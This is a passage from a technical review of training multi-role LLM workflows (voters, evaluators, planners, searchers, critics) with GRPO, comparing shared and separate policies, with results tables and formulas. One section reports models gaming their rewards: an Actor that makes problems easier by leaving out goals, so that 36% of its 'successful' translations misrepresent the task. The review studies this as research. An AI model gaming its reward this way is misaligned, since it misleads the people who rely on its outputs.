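| Voting | 1.7B | 31.2 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Voting | 4B | 53.0 | 59.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 0.6B | 13.0 | 31.6 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 1.7B | 32.1 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 4B | 54.8 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 76.1 |

Separate policies reached a higher peak than a shared policy in seven of the nine mathematics pairs and tied in the other two. They also learned faster in nearly every pair. The differences were smaller in code. Over the same number of steps, separate policies clearly led only in the generator–evaluator workflow at the two smaller sizes. At 4B, the shared generator and evaluator reached 38.1% in code and the separate ones reached 30.3%, but the separate run ended 70 steps before the shared run peaked.

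When the single agent filled every role, it matched or outperformed the trained voting and orchestrator workflows. Only the generator and evaluator with separate policies did better, by about 7, 9 and 3 points in mathematics from the smallest model to the largest. In code, they did better at the two smaller sizes but scored 9 points lower than the single agent at the largest, 4B.

In mathematics, the voters' own answers were on average 9.7 points less accurate than the single agent's, and the workers' were 11.8 points less. In code, the gaps were 1.6 and 3.5 points. Shared weights can't be the main cause, because the solving roles also fell behind with separate adapters. The common reward explains part of the gap. When each voter in the 1.7B run with separate adapters was rewarded for its own answer, the workflow's peak rose from 50.9% to 56.0%, although the voters still fell below the single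 agent later in training.

### What the generator and evaluator learned

The pair's success depended on the length limit. In mathematics, each response could have at most 5,120 tokens, and the untrained 4B generator hit that limit on 4% of its first attempts. After training with separate policies, it hit the limit on 60% of them, but 98% of its finished attempts were correct. The evaluator sent the unfinished attempts back, and the generator then solved 503 of the 838. Accuracy rose from 40% on first attempts to 75% on final answers.

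Little of this required the evaluator to judge mathematics. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that retried any answer cut off by the length limit, the 4B generator scored 74.9%, compared with 75.2% with the trained evaluator. Extra length also accounts for most of the pair's advantage over a single response at the two larger model sizes. At 4B, a single agent allowed 15,360 tokens scored 76.3%.

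Before training, the 4B evaluator accepted 79% of the correct first attempts that the generator had finished. With separate policies, this rate rose to 99%, but with a shared policy it had fallen to 43% at the last checkpoint sampled. Rejecting correct answers reduced accuracy only slightly, because the generator usually gave the right answer again, so the reward did little to discourage it. Sharing may have caused the difference, but the acceptance rate in the shared run had been about 66% only five steps earlier, and one run isn't enough to tell a lasting tendency from a brief swing.

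At 0.6B, the evaluator was largely solving the problems itself. In 344 of the 408 problems that the separate pair solved after a wrong first attempt, the evaluator stated the correct answer before the generator did. The fixed rule, which gives the generator no such help, scored 5 points lower than the trained evaluator at this size.

### Gradient share

Most of the shared policy's slowness in mathematics showed up in the solving roles. To explain it, Zeng and colleagues looked at how GRPO combines the outputs in a batch. Their loss first averages over the tokens within each output and then over the outputs:

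$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\ell_{i,t},$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs, $n_i$ is the length of output $i$ and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on its token $t$. Suppose a batch contains one verdict of 100 tokens and one solution of 5,000. Each makes up half of the loss, so a token in the verdict has 50 times the weight of a token in the solution. If the loss instead averaged over all 5,100 tokens at once, the verdict would make up only about 2% of it.

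Equal weight in the loss doesn't guarantee gradients of equal length either. The gradients from different tokens point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, and more can cancel in a longer output. If the tokens' gradients were independent and similar in size, the length of their average would shrink with the square root of the number of tokens, and the verdict's gradient would be about seven times as long as the solution's.

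Gradient share is the length of one role's gradient divided by the sum of the lengths for all roles. In the voting workflow, the aggregator makes one call in four, so an even split would give it 25%. In the shared 1.7B mathematics run, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average while the voters wrote 2,241, and its share was between 76% and 90%. At 4B, its share was between 91% and 96%. In code at 1.7B, where both roles wrote about 850 tokens, its share was between 15% and 33%. When Zeng and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, the deciding roles' shares in mathematics fell to about an even split or less.

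With separate policies, the aggregator's gradient was just as dominant, at 78–89% of the total in the 1.7B mathematics run, but it changed only the aggregator's own adapter. Adam's rescaling also let the voters' adapter take full-sized steps even though its gradients were small. With one adapter for both roles, most of each step came from the aggregator's gradient. The shared adapter moved farther per training step than the fastest separate adapter in 17 of the 18 pairs, so its slow learning wasn't due to its weights changing too little.

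Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining the shared 1.7B voting workflow with each output's loss multiplied by the average output length for its role. The only change was that the voters contributed a larger share of the gradient. The reweighted run reached 90% of the gain that both it and the ordinary shared run achieved by step 136, while the ordinary run took until step 281. The separate policies reached the equivalent point in their own comparison at step 109. The reweighted run peaked at 49.2%, within noise of the separate policies' 50.9%.

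### Weighting or gradient conflict

In one workflow at one model size, reweighting therefore removed most of the gap in speed and all of the measurable gap in peak accuracy. But when voters were graded on their own answers, those with separate adapters led those in the ordinary shared run by 7.3 points early in training and by 4.9 at the peak. Reweighting closed only 56% of the early gap and 43% of the peak gap.

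Zeng and colleagues' measurements show little sign of gradient conflict, which could account for some of the rest. In all seven shared runs for which they report it, the dot product of the solving role's gradient with the summed gradient was positive, so to first order the shared steps still helped the solvers, though only very slightly.

The two roles' gradients also appear to have been nearly at right angles. In the 4B voting run, the voters' share peaked at 9.1%, so their gradient was at most about a tenth as long as the aggregator's. At right angles, a gradient of that length would supply $0.1^2/(1+0.1^2)$, or about 1%, of the squared length of the summed gradient, and the highest measured value was 1.0%. The other voting runs closely fit this pattern, so in a typical step these roles neither helped nor hurt each other much.

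This test could miss a weak but persistent conflict. Gradients measured on a limited sample of outputs are noisy, and noise spread over millions of weights tends to be nearly perpendicular to any other gradient. The test also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Adam computes its updates differently. The remaining gap between the voters could equally come from the separate policies' extra trainable weights or separate optimizer statistics. Even so, the result resembles what Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues found in older multi-task networks, where well-chosen fixed weights on the task losses did as well as methods built to remove conflict.

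A developer who sees a shared policy learning slowly should therefore try reweighting the roles before giving each its own parameters. Zeng and colleagues tried only one weighting. Testing several, each over multiple random seeds, would show how much of the remaining gap reweighting can close.

### Why separate policies decline after their peak

The separate policies often lost their lead. In the 1.7B voting workflow, they peaked at step 190 and had fallen to 40.7% by step 300, when the shared policy was at 46.5% and still improving. All four mathematics runs that used separate policies with voters or workers, at 1.7B and 4B, clearly declined, as did the separate generator and evaluator at 1.7B. Reweighting made the shared policy decline too, from 49.2% to 34.7%.

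Unlike the other roles, voters and workers each run as three parallel copies on every problem. Zeng and colleagues took one optimizer step for every 512 outputs, and each voter produced 512 outputs per training step, so the voters' separate adapter took three optimizer steps for each one the aggregator's took. The voters' adapter kept moving in a steadier direction than chance would produce, and its outputs became more random. In the 1.7B run, the length limit cut off 22% of the voters' answers at step 130 and 47% at step 300. Accuracy on the training problems also fell, so the model wasn't simply overfitting to them.

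Three more runs narrow down the cause. When each voter was rewarded for its own answer, accuracy still fell by 8.3 points after the peak. When the team removed the aggregator and trained only the generator, with the same three optimizer steps, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. So the decline doesn't depend on the common reward or a second role. In the third run, the team merged the voters' outputs into one batch, so their adapter took one optimizer step per training step. This run learned about as fast, reaching 51.1% at step 190, but kept improving to 60.9% at step 470 and ended at 58.9% at step 500.

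The number of optimizer steps can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary shared adapter took four per training step and stayed close to its peak. Most of the gradient in that run came from the aggregator. The reweighted run also took four steps, but much more of its gradient came from the voters, and it collapsed. The aggregator's large share of the gradient seems to have slowed the voters' learning and kept them from drifting.

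The merged run also weakens the case against training voters in a team. It peaked at 60.9%, compared with 53.9% for the single agent's best single response and 57.8% for its majority vote over three samples. The second comparison somewhat favours the merged run, because the single agent had trained for only 290 steps when it voted. Still, the finding that voting gains nothing over a single agent may depend on how many steps the voters' adapter trains for.

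All these results come from Qwen3 models of at most 4 billion parameters, trained with adapters, with one run per setting. The team chose each run's peak using the same problems it reports scores on, which favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates. Separate policies look better when the runs are compared at their peaks than at the end. At the last step that both 1.7B voting runs reached, the shared policy was ahead by 5.8 points.

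### Other comparisons of shared and separate policies

Other teams have found that neither a shared policy nor separate policies are consistently better. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of roles on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In code, a coder wrote a program and a tester wrote tests for it. In mathematics, a reasoner worked in words and a tool user ran code. Each role's reward combined the team's result with a score for that role's own work. For example, the tester received a higher reward if a program known to be correct passed its tests.

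The paper's method, AT-GRPO, also changes how GRPO forms its groups. After the first turn, a role's prompt contains whatever the roles wrote earlier, so outputs from different runs of the workflow answer different prompts. AT-GRPO therefore samples four outputs from the same prompt at every turn and compares them only with each other. It then continues from the output with the highest reward.

In code, separate policies led by 1.0 to 3.1 points on three benchmarks at 1.7B. At 8B, they led by 2.8 and 0.7 points on two benchmarks and tied on the third. In mathematics, the shared policy led by 39.6% to 35.2% on OlympiadBench at 1.7B, but the two tied at 8B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mathematics roles overlap more, so examples from one can help train the other, while writing code and writing tests are more distinct. That would explain the OlympiadBench result at 1.7B, but not why separate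 policies led by 7.0 and 4.8 points on two sets of AIME problems at 8B, although each set has only 30 problems.

Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between roles directly in a route-finding task, where a tool user wrote and ran programs while an executor checked the results and chose the moves. Two 1.7B policies, each trained separately for one role, solved 96% of the tasks. With their roles swapped, they solved only 6%, compared with 10% for the untrained model playing both roles. Training in one role evidently didn't teach either policy to perform the other, though part of the failure could come from output in the wrong format. A shared policy trained in both roles also reached 96%, so one set of weights could support both skills.

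### Rewards measured against the wrong average

The choice of average in GRPO can also reverse the comparison. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, studied workflows in which some roles act only on some attempts at a problem. GRPO's usual mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ cover the rewards of all the attempts. If role $k$ acts mainly in attempts that go badly, its own mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ will differ from these. Leaving aside a correction that they found to be small, the average squared length of the role's gradient grows by a factor of

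$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed, and a role acts only in the failed attempt and one successful one. Across all eight attempts, the mean is 0.875 and the variance is 0.109. Across the role's two attempts, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. The squared difference between the means is 0.141, so the factor is $(0.25 + 0.141)/0.109$, or about 3.6. Dr. MAS removes this inflation by using each role's own mean and standard deviation, which brings the factor to 1.

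In one test, a verifier decided whether a question needed more evidence, a search agent looked for it, and an answer agent wrote the reply. With the usual average, three separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.0% and a shared model scored 41.5%. The verifier had stopped calling the search agent. With an average for each role, the separate models scored 43.8% and the shared model scored 42.5%. Running only the first comparison would have made sharing look 13.5 points better.

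Feng and colleagues trained a math solver together with a verifier that could ask for another attempt, much like the generator and evaluator. With an average for each role, separate models scored 61.1% and the shared model 59.0% at 4B. At 8B, the shared model scored 62.3% and separate models 60.7%. This apparent reversal with size depends on one test of 30 problems, AIME 2024, where the shared 8B model scored ten points higher. Over the other five benchmarks, the two arrangements scored about the same at 8B.

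These gaps are much smaller than those in the earlier mathematics runs, where using separate policies for the generator and evaluator gained 7 to 10 points. Zeng and colleagues already gave each role its own average, so this correction can't explain the difference. The experiments also differ in that Feng's team trained whole models instead of adapters and used software that took the same number of optimizer steps for every model. Either could matter, but neither team varied them when comparing shared and separate policies.

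### Roles with opposed aims

The roles in these workflows all benefit from a correct answer. But in *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to play both sides of zero-sum games (tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation). The players' opposed rewards needn't produce opposed gradients, because they apply to different outputs. When the first player wins, the update makes the winner's moves more likely under the first player's prompt and the loser's moves less likely under the second player's.

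One network could learn to play both sides of a game. Training on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues didn't train a separate network for each side, so we can't tell whether sharing one network helped or hindered these gains.

Their training did need a separate baseline for each role. A baseline is a player's expected reward, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward the player earns. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest. If a win earns 1 and a loss −1, the first player averages 0.2 and the second −0.2. A single baseline for both would always be zero because their rewards cancel. The second player's moves would then lose probability more often than they gained it, however good they were. This effect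 averages out over many games, but it adds noise to the gradient in any one batch. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game.

Without these baselines, the gradients spiked and then shrank almost to zero. The model's written reasoning fell from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it began to reply with little more than a move. This habit of answering without reasoning spread beyond the games, from the players' roles to the solver's. The model's score in mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, fell from 35% to 12% at around the point where it stopped writing out its reasoning.

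## Planners and searchers trained with the roles that carry out their plans

A planner leaves part of the job to another role, so its reward depends on work it doesn't do. Training could teach it to break problems into parts, hand those parts over, and wait for more information before answering. If the same weights must also solve problems, breaking problems into parts could still help, but delegating and deferring could hurt because a solver has nobody to delegate to and eventually has to answer.

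Most of the evidence comes from search agents, which look things up before they answer. Zeng and colleagues gave their orchestrator and workers a shared reward, which doesn't distinguish their contributions. Researchers who train search agents have tried to give each role its own reward.

### How a searcher earns its reward

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, divided the work between a searcher and a generator. The searcher writes queries, reads the results and decides when to stop, with at most four rounds of searching. The generator receives the question and the retrieved passages, and either answers or abstains. Let $s$ be 1 if the passages contain the correct answer, $v$ be 1 if the generator abstains, and $a$ be 1 if its answer is correct, with each 0 otherwise. In their method, called DAC, the rewards are

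$$r_{\text{searcher}} = s(1-v), \qquad r_{\text{generator}} = s\,a + (1-s)\,v.$$

If the searcher finds the right passage but the generator misreads it, the searcher earns 1 and the generator earns 0. If the searcher finds nothing useful and the generator abstains, the rewards are reversed. The searcher also earns nothing for a good passage if the generator abstains, which pushes the searcher towards evidence that the generator can use.

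With these rewards, a shared Qwen3-8B model averaged 47.2% on seven question-answering benchmarks. Rewarding the searcher for correct final answers instead lowered the average by 1.6 points, and searching improved more slowly. Rewarding it only for finding sufficient evidence lowered the average by 2.2 points, because the searcher got better at finding evidence faster than the generator got better at using it.

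Rewarding abstention can make the generator too cautious. Park and colleagues countered this by adding irrelevant passages to some of the evidence that was sufficient to answer the question, so that the generator practised answering despite them. Without this practice the average fell by 2.6 points, even though the test prompt no longer offered the option to abstain. The habit of abstaining during training had apparently made the generator somewhat worse at answering. It learned this habit from its own reward, though, and not necessarily from sharing weights with the searcher.

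### A planner and a synthesizer that did better together

*IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the work differently. Its planner sees only the question and a running summary. It either issues new queries or gives the final answer, so it also does the last part of a solver's job. The synthesizer reads the search results and rewrites the summary, but can't search or answer.

A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, first played both roles to produce training examples. Wu and colleagues kept about 10,000 search sessions that ended in a correct answer, which gave about 87,000 examples of single turns. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on all of these examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned two other copies, each on the examples from one role. The table shows accuracy in percent.

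| Benchmark | Questions | Shared model | Separate models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 23.7 | 21.2 | 2.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 289 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 1.7 |
| GAIA | 103 | 47.6 | 43.5 | 4.1 |
| Xbench-2505 | 100 | 61.0 | 55.0 | 6.0 |
| Xbench-2510 | 100 | 38.0 | 35.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | | 44.1 | 40.6 | 3.5 |

The largest gap was only six questions, so no single gap is decisive, but the separate models did worse on all five benchmarks even though they had twice as many parameters between them.

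Wu and colleagues then trained the shared model with reinforcement learning. Each output's reward combined the correctness of the final answer with a score from another language model, which graded the planner and the synthesizer against different checklists. When GRPO compared each output only with others from the same role, the average rose to 50.7%. When it pooled the roles, the average was 47.2%, below the 48.9% from rewarding the final answer alone. Feng and colleagues found a similar problem with a common average.

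During this training, the average number of search rounds before the planner answered rose from about 4 to 12, then settled at 7 or 8 while accuracy kept rising. The trained planner still sometimes stopped too soon and gave an answer that didn't address the question. Letting it retry that step once raised its score on Xbench-2510 from 37% to 46%. At least on these questions, answering too early was a bigger problem than searching too long.

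### A searcher and a generator that did better apart

Park and colleagues found the opposite when they compared shared and separate adapters. They trained either one rank-64 adapter for both roles or a rank-32 adapter for each role, so the total number of trainable parameters was the same. On Qwen3-8B, the shared adapter answered slightly more training questions correctly at first, but the separate adapters then overtook it and widened their lead.

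At the end of training, the dedicated adapters averaged 46.6% on the seven benchmarks and the shared adapter 45.2%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 39.8% and 38.5%. Park and colleagues suggest that training in each role helps the others early on, and that separate weights reduce interference as the roles become more specialised.

Differences in learning rate could also explain these results. On Qwen3-8B, the dedicated searcher trained at a fifth of the shared adapter's rate, so the separate pair could have fallen behind at first even without any transfer between roles. On Qwen2.5-7B, both dedicated adapters trained at a tenth of the shared rate. Given how strongly learning rates affected Xin and colleagues' comparisons, a gap of 1.3 or 1.4 points is weak evidence of interference. A single shared model with all its weights trained scored higher than both adapter arrangements, at 47.2% on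 Qwen3-8B and 42.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, but Park and colleagues didn't train two full models for comparison.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The shared model in the IterSynth comparison may have done better because it trained on more data. Each separate model saw only its own role's examples, about half of the total. With the same batch size and number of passes, it would also have taken about 340 optimizer steps instead of 680. Wu and colleagues attribute the shared model's lead to skills that both roles need, such as judging whether evidence is relevant. But more text from a strong teacher might help regardless of which role it came from. Giving each separate model twice as many examples of its own role would distinguish these explanations. If the gap closed, the shared model's lead came from having more training material.

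The lack of the other role's data can't by itself explain the disagreement, because each dedicated adapter in DAC also trained only on its own role. The content of the data may matter more. A model can learn more from the other role's examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a stronger model wrote them, than in reinforcement learning, where the model wrote the text itself and training adds only a judgement of it.

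The length of training could also matter. If sharing helps early and hurts later, training of the IterSynth models may have ended while sharing still helped. Testing shared and separate models throughout a longer supervised run would show whether the separate models catch up.

The kind of training seems the most likely of these explanations, but neither team tried both kinds. Wu and colleagues compared shared and separate models only after supervised fine-tuning, and Park and colleagues compared them only under reinforcement learning. The roles also differ, because one role both plans and answers in IterSynth, while DAC gives these jobs to different roles. DAC's roles may therefore have less in common.

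### Reasoning and tool use in one agent

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, looked for interference within a single output. Their agent reasons, writes a search query, reads the results and reasons again. It does all this under one prompt, so reasoning and tool use are not separate roles in the usual sense. They count tokens inside a search call as tool use and all other tokens the model writes as reasoning, including the final answer and the decision to open a search call.

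Li and colleagues built six variants of the agent. To train one skill alone, they let only that skill's tokens contribute to the gradient. They also built two hybrids in which different models generated the two kinds of token.

| Variant | Weights that write the reasoning | Weights that write the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Untrained | Untrained |
| Reasoning only | Trained on reasoning | Trained on reasoning |
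| Tool use only | Trained on tool use | Trained on tool use |
| Joint | Trained on both | Trained on both |
| Reasoning hybrid | Trained on reasoning | Untrained |
| Tool hybrid | Untrained | Trained on tool use |

Each variant answered every question 50 times. Li and colleagues turned its success rate $p$ into log-odds, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and solved for a set of coefficients on each question. The one for the interaction between reasoning and tool use works out as

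$$\lambda = (z_{\text{joint}} - z_{\text{base}}) - (z_{\text{reasoning}} - z_{\text{base}}) - (z_{\text{tool}} - z_{\text{base}}).$$

Li and colleagues use the term interference for cases where joint training gains less than the two separate gains added together. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and found interference on most questions in every combination of model and dataset.

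The coefficient $\lambda$ can be negative even when joint training improves the agent. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the tool-trained model 50% and the reasoning-trained model 60%. Their odds are 1 to 4, 1 to 1 and 3 to 2, so tool training multiplies the odds by 4 and reasoning training by 6. Together they should multiply the odds by 24, giving 6 to 1, or about 86%. If the joint model scores 75%, it beats both specialists, but its odds are 3 to 1, half the predicted odds, so $\lambda$ is $\log\frac{1}{2}$, or about −0.7.

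The coefficient can be negative even without interference if the two gains overlap. If training on queries also improves the reasoning, adding the gains counts that improvement twice. A ceiling on measurable accuracy can also make the coefficient negative. If the base model is right half the time and each specialist is right 49 times in 50, the formula gives expected odds of 2,401 to 1, far higher than 50 attempts can measure. Li and colleagues found the negative values concentrated on questions with high accuracy, which fits overlap and a ceiling as well as it fits interference.

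They attribute the interference to the two kinds of token needing different updates. The gradients from reasoning and tool use were nearly at right angles, while gradients from the same kind of token in different attempts were much better aligned. By the first-order rule, though, gradients at right angles don't conflict. But they can still slow learning. If the gradients are equally long and the optimizer limits the length of each step, a combined step gives each skill about 71% of the progress that a separate step would.

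### What separate adapters gained

A more direct test is to give each role its own parameters. Li and colleagues' method, DART, freezes the network and switches between an adapter for reasoning and an adapter for tool use as the model writes. Compared with training all the weights of one shared network, DART raised the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 33.6% to 39.9% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 39.6% to 42.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version. For Qwen3-14B, it raised the average on four benchmarks from 48.0% to 49.7%, over three random seeds.

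Extra adapter capacity doesn't seem to explain DART's gains, because a single adapter with the same total rank did about as well as the fully trained network. DART retrieved the answer more often, and it answered more accurately when both agents received the same passages. It was ahead after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the idea that sharing hurts only in long training.

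Li and colleagues also tested DART's tool adapter with untrained weights handling the reasoning. On one benchmark it scored 37.2%, compared with 24.8% for the tool hybrid, both built on the 3-billion-parameter model. They read this as evidence that joint training degrades each skill. But the tool hybrid's weights had never been trained on reasoning, so joint training can't have degraded them. The result fits better with the idea that a tool adapter learns more when it is trained alongside a reasoner that is also improving.

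Park and colleagues tested DART and found a much smaller benefit. They left out a supervised warm-up and the special search tags that they attribute to the original recipe, and compared DART with the best of four versions of the shared baseline. DART led by 0.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B and tied on Qwen3-8B. With the warm-up and tags restored, it scored about 45% on Qwen3-8B, no better than the baseline without them. The benefit of separating reasoning from tool use therefore seems to depend heavily on the training recipe and on how well the shared model is tuned.

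### An actor, a judge and an editor

Deferring can also be a problem when a later role repairs the first role's work. In Zhang and colleagues' model with an Actor, a Judge and an Editor, a conventional program called a solver tries to find a plan from the Actor's translation of the problem, and the Editor steps in only if the solver fails. If the Actor's reward depended only on the final result, a good Editor would let accurate and inaccurate translations earn the same reward, so training would do little to make the Actor's translations more accurate.

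Zhang and colleagues therefore reward the Actor for its first attempt:

$$R_{\text{Actor}} = b_0 + 0.3\,s_J, \qquad R_{\text{Editor}} = b_T - 0.1\,T.$$

Here $b_0$ is 1 if the solver succeeds on the first translation, $s_J$ is the Judge's score between 0 and 1, and $b_T$ is 1 if the solver succeeds after $T$ repairs. The Actor's first attempts succeeded on 46.2% of problems on average, and up to five repairs raised this to 70.8%.

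A translation can also succeed by making the problem easier, for instance by leaving out a goal. When solver success was the only reward, 36% of successful translations misrepresented the original task, compared with 6% in the full system.

Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing about 95% of the weights helps prevent such shortcuts. If the Actor had its own network, training could change any of its $P$ weights to raise its reward without making it more faithful. In a shared network, most such changes would also disturb the Judge or the Editor, so training could freely change only the $h$ weights in the Actor's private head. In their model, the largest reward gain from such changes in one small step grows with $\sqrt{P}$ for separate networks and $\sqrt{h}$ for a shared one. Since each private head holds about 1.67% of the weights, sharing would make that gain about eight times smaller.

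This assumes that no change to the shared weights leaves both the Judge and the Editor unaffected. The nearly perpendicular gradients in other studies suggest that many changes to a network can help one role and barely affect another. The team's ablation on Mystery BlocksWorld also offers little support. The Actor and Editor scored zero there without the Judge, but in the faithfulness test a version without the Judge correctly solved 13% of problems in the same domain, which casts further doubt on the ablation's zeros.

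### Training a planner alone

These studies' evidence on planners comes only from joint training. None of them trains a planner alone and then tests the same weights as a solver, critic or verifier.

One method that Park and colleagues re-ran, s3, trains only the searcher. A frozen model writes the answers, so the searcher's training can't affect them through shared weights. The results mainly show how much scores can depend on answer format. On Qwen2.5-7B, s3 scored 14.0% when answers had to match the reference exactly and 48.9% when a language model judged their meaning. The frozen model had never learned to give the short answers that exact matching requires.

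Park and colleagues also trained the answering role alone for about 100 steps at the end of joint training. The searcher used the same weights but received no reward during this stage. The average score rose from 47.2% to 47.9%, so searching can't have become much worse, although better answers could have offset a small decline in search.

Li and colleagues' six variants include the closest test of transfer from searching to answering. The tool-trained model and the tool hybrid write queries with the same weights, but the hybrid reasons with untrained weights. The tool-trained model did better on most questions, which suggests that learning to write queries also improved its reasoning. Part of the difference could be because the hybrid combines two models that were never trained together. Writing a query is also only a small part of planning, so the result doesn't show how learning to decompose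 or delegate would affect a solver.

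## What training as a critic does to problem solving

Unlike in the planner studies, several teams have trained a model only as a critic and then tested the same weights as a solver. In most of their experiments, the model also got better at solving problems. But critic training sometimes made solving worse, and it can lead a model to criticise when it should answer or to revise answers that were already right.

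### Two ways to train a critic

One way to train a model as a critic is to have it imitate written critiques. In an example from *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025), the input is a question about how mitosis helps to sustain life, followed by a student's answer. The answer is right about growth and tissue repair but wrongly adds that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. The target output is a critique by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which approves most of the answer, explains that eggs and sperm come from a different process, meiosis, and ends with the verdict "wrong". The model therefore learns from the explanation as well as the verdict.

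The other way is to let the model write its own critiques and reward it for correct verdicts. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the model a programming problem and a submitted program, and ask it to end its critique with T if the program is correct and F if it isn't. If the program fails half its tests, the right verdict is F, and a critique that reaches F for a bad reason earns the same reward as one that finds the bug.

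Both methods have weaknesses. *Critique to Verify* (2025) argues that labeling solutions right or wrong doesn't teach a model why a solution fails. *RefCritic* (2025) found that imitation alone didn't produce thorough critiques. The critiques became deeper when the model was also rewarded for accurate verdicts and for feedback that helped a solver.

### Imitating critiques instead of solutions

Wang, Yue and Chen took 50,000 question-and-answer pairs from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational websites, about two-thirds of it mathematics. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and judged about 56% of the answers correct. The researchers fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on these critiques. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the original answers, on 50,000 answers GPT-4o had approved, or on answers GPT-4o wrote. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics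 benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Original answers | Approved answers | GPT-4o's answers | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

The fairest comparison is with training on GPT-4o's own answers, because GPT-4o also wrote the critiques. Training on the critiques led to scores that were 3.5, 11.8 and 6.7 points higher.

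Training on critiques helped even though about 20% of the 50 that Wang, Yue and Chen inspected contained mistakes, such as approving a miscalculated root or rejecting a sound answer. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.0%, 5.1 points lower than with GPT-4o's critiques and only slightly better than when it was trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers. Length explains little of the advantage, since shorter critiques still gave 55.2%. Critiques of the model's own answers gave 55.1%, so it didn't much matter who had written the answers.

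### Rewarding verdicts in mathematics

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares critic training and solver training under reinforcement learning. The base models couldn't reliably write critiques in the required format, so the researchers first fine-tuned every model on 1,339 critiques by GPT-5. They then trained one copy only as a critic, one only as a solver and one in both roles, using the same 16,000 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.7 for a correct verdict.

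The critic-only copy judged answers that the team had sampled in advance, half of which were right. The copy trained in both roles, a method the team calls GC-RL, judged answers it had recently written. For each question, the team kept one right and one wrong answer, and dropped questions that every attempt got right or every attempt got wrong. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent.

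| Model | Solving, before | Solving, critic only | Solving, solver only | Solving, both | Judging, critic only | Judging, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 43.2 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.3 | 20.1 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 74.9 |

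Critic-only training improved solving in all five models, by between a quarter and just under half as much as solver-only training did. Training both roles beat solver-only training by 2.2 to 2.8 points. But the joint runs generated critiques as well as answers and converged more slowly, so part of that margin may come from extra computation. The joint runs also compared answers and critiques with a common average. Wu and colleagues got worse results from a common average than from separate ones, so GC-RL might gain more with a separate average for each role.

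The low starting scores make the critic-only gains hard to interpret. Before reinforcement learning, Yang's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 11.0% of MATH500, while Chen and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 52.2%, although by majority vote. Yang's model may have been able to solve many more problems but not to give the answers in the form the grader expected. If so, any training that taught it to finish with a clear conclusion would have raised its score. Its solving accuracy nearly doubled after critic training, but it judged correctly only 57.0% of the time on a test where guessing scores 50%, so better judgement can't explain much of the improvement.

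The Llama model is a better test because it was already tuned to follow instructions, and it still gained 5.1 points. However, Yang and colleagues give no solving scores from before the fine-tuning on GPT-5's critiques. If that fine-tuning made the models worse at solving, some of the gain could be recovery of lost ability.

### A harsh critic and a failing solver

The mixture of right and wrong answers affects how harsh a critic becomes. Let $q$ be the share of right answers, $P_1$ the chance that the critic accepts a right answer and $P_2$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The expected reward for a verdict is

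$$0.7\,[\,q P_1 + (1-q) P_2\,].$$

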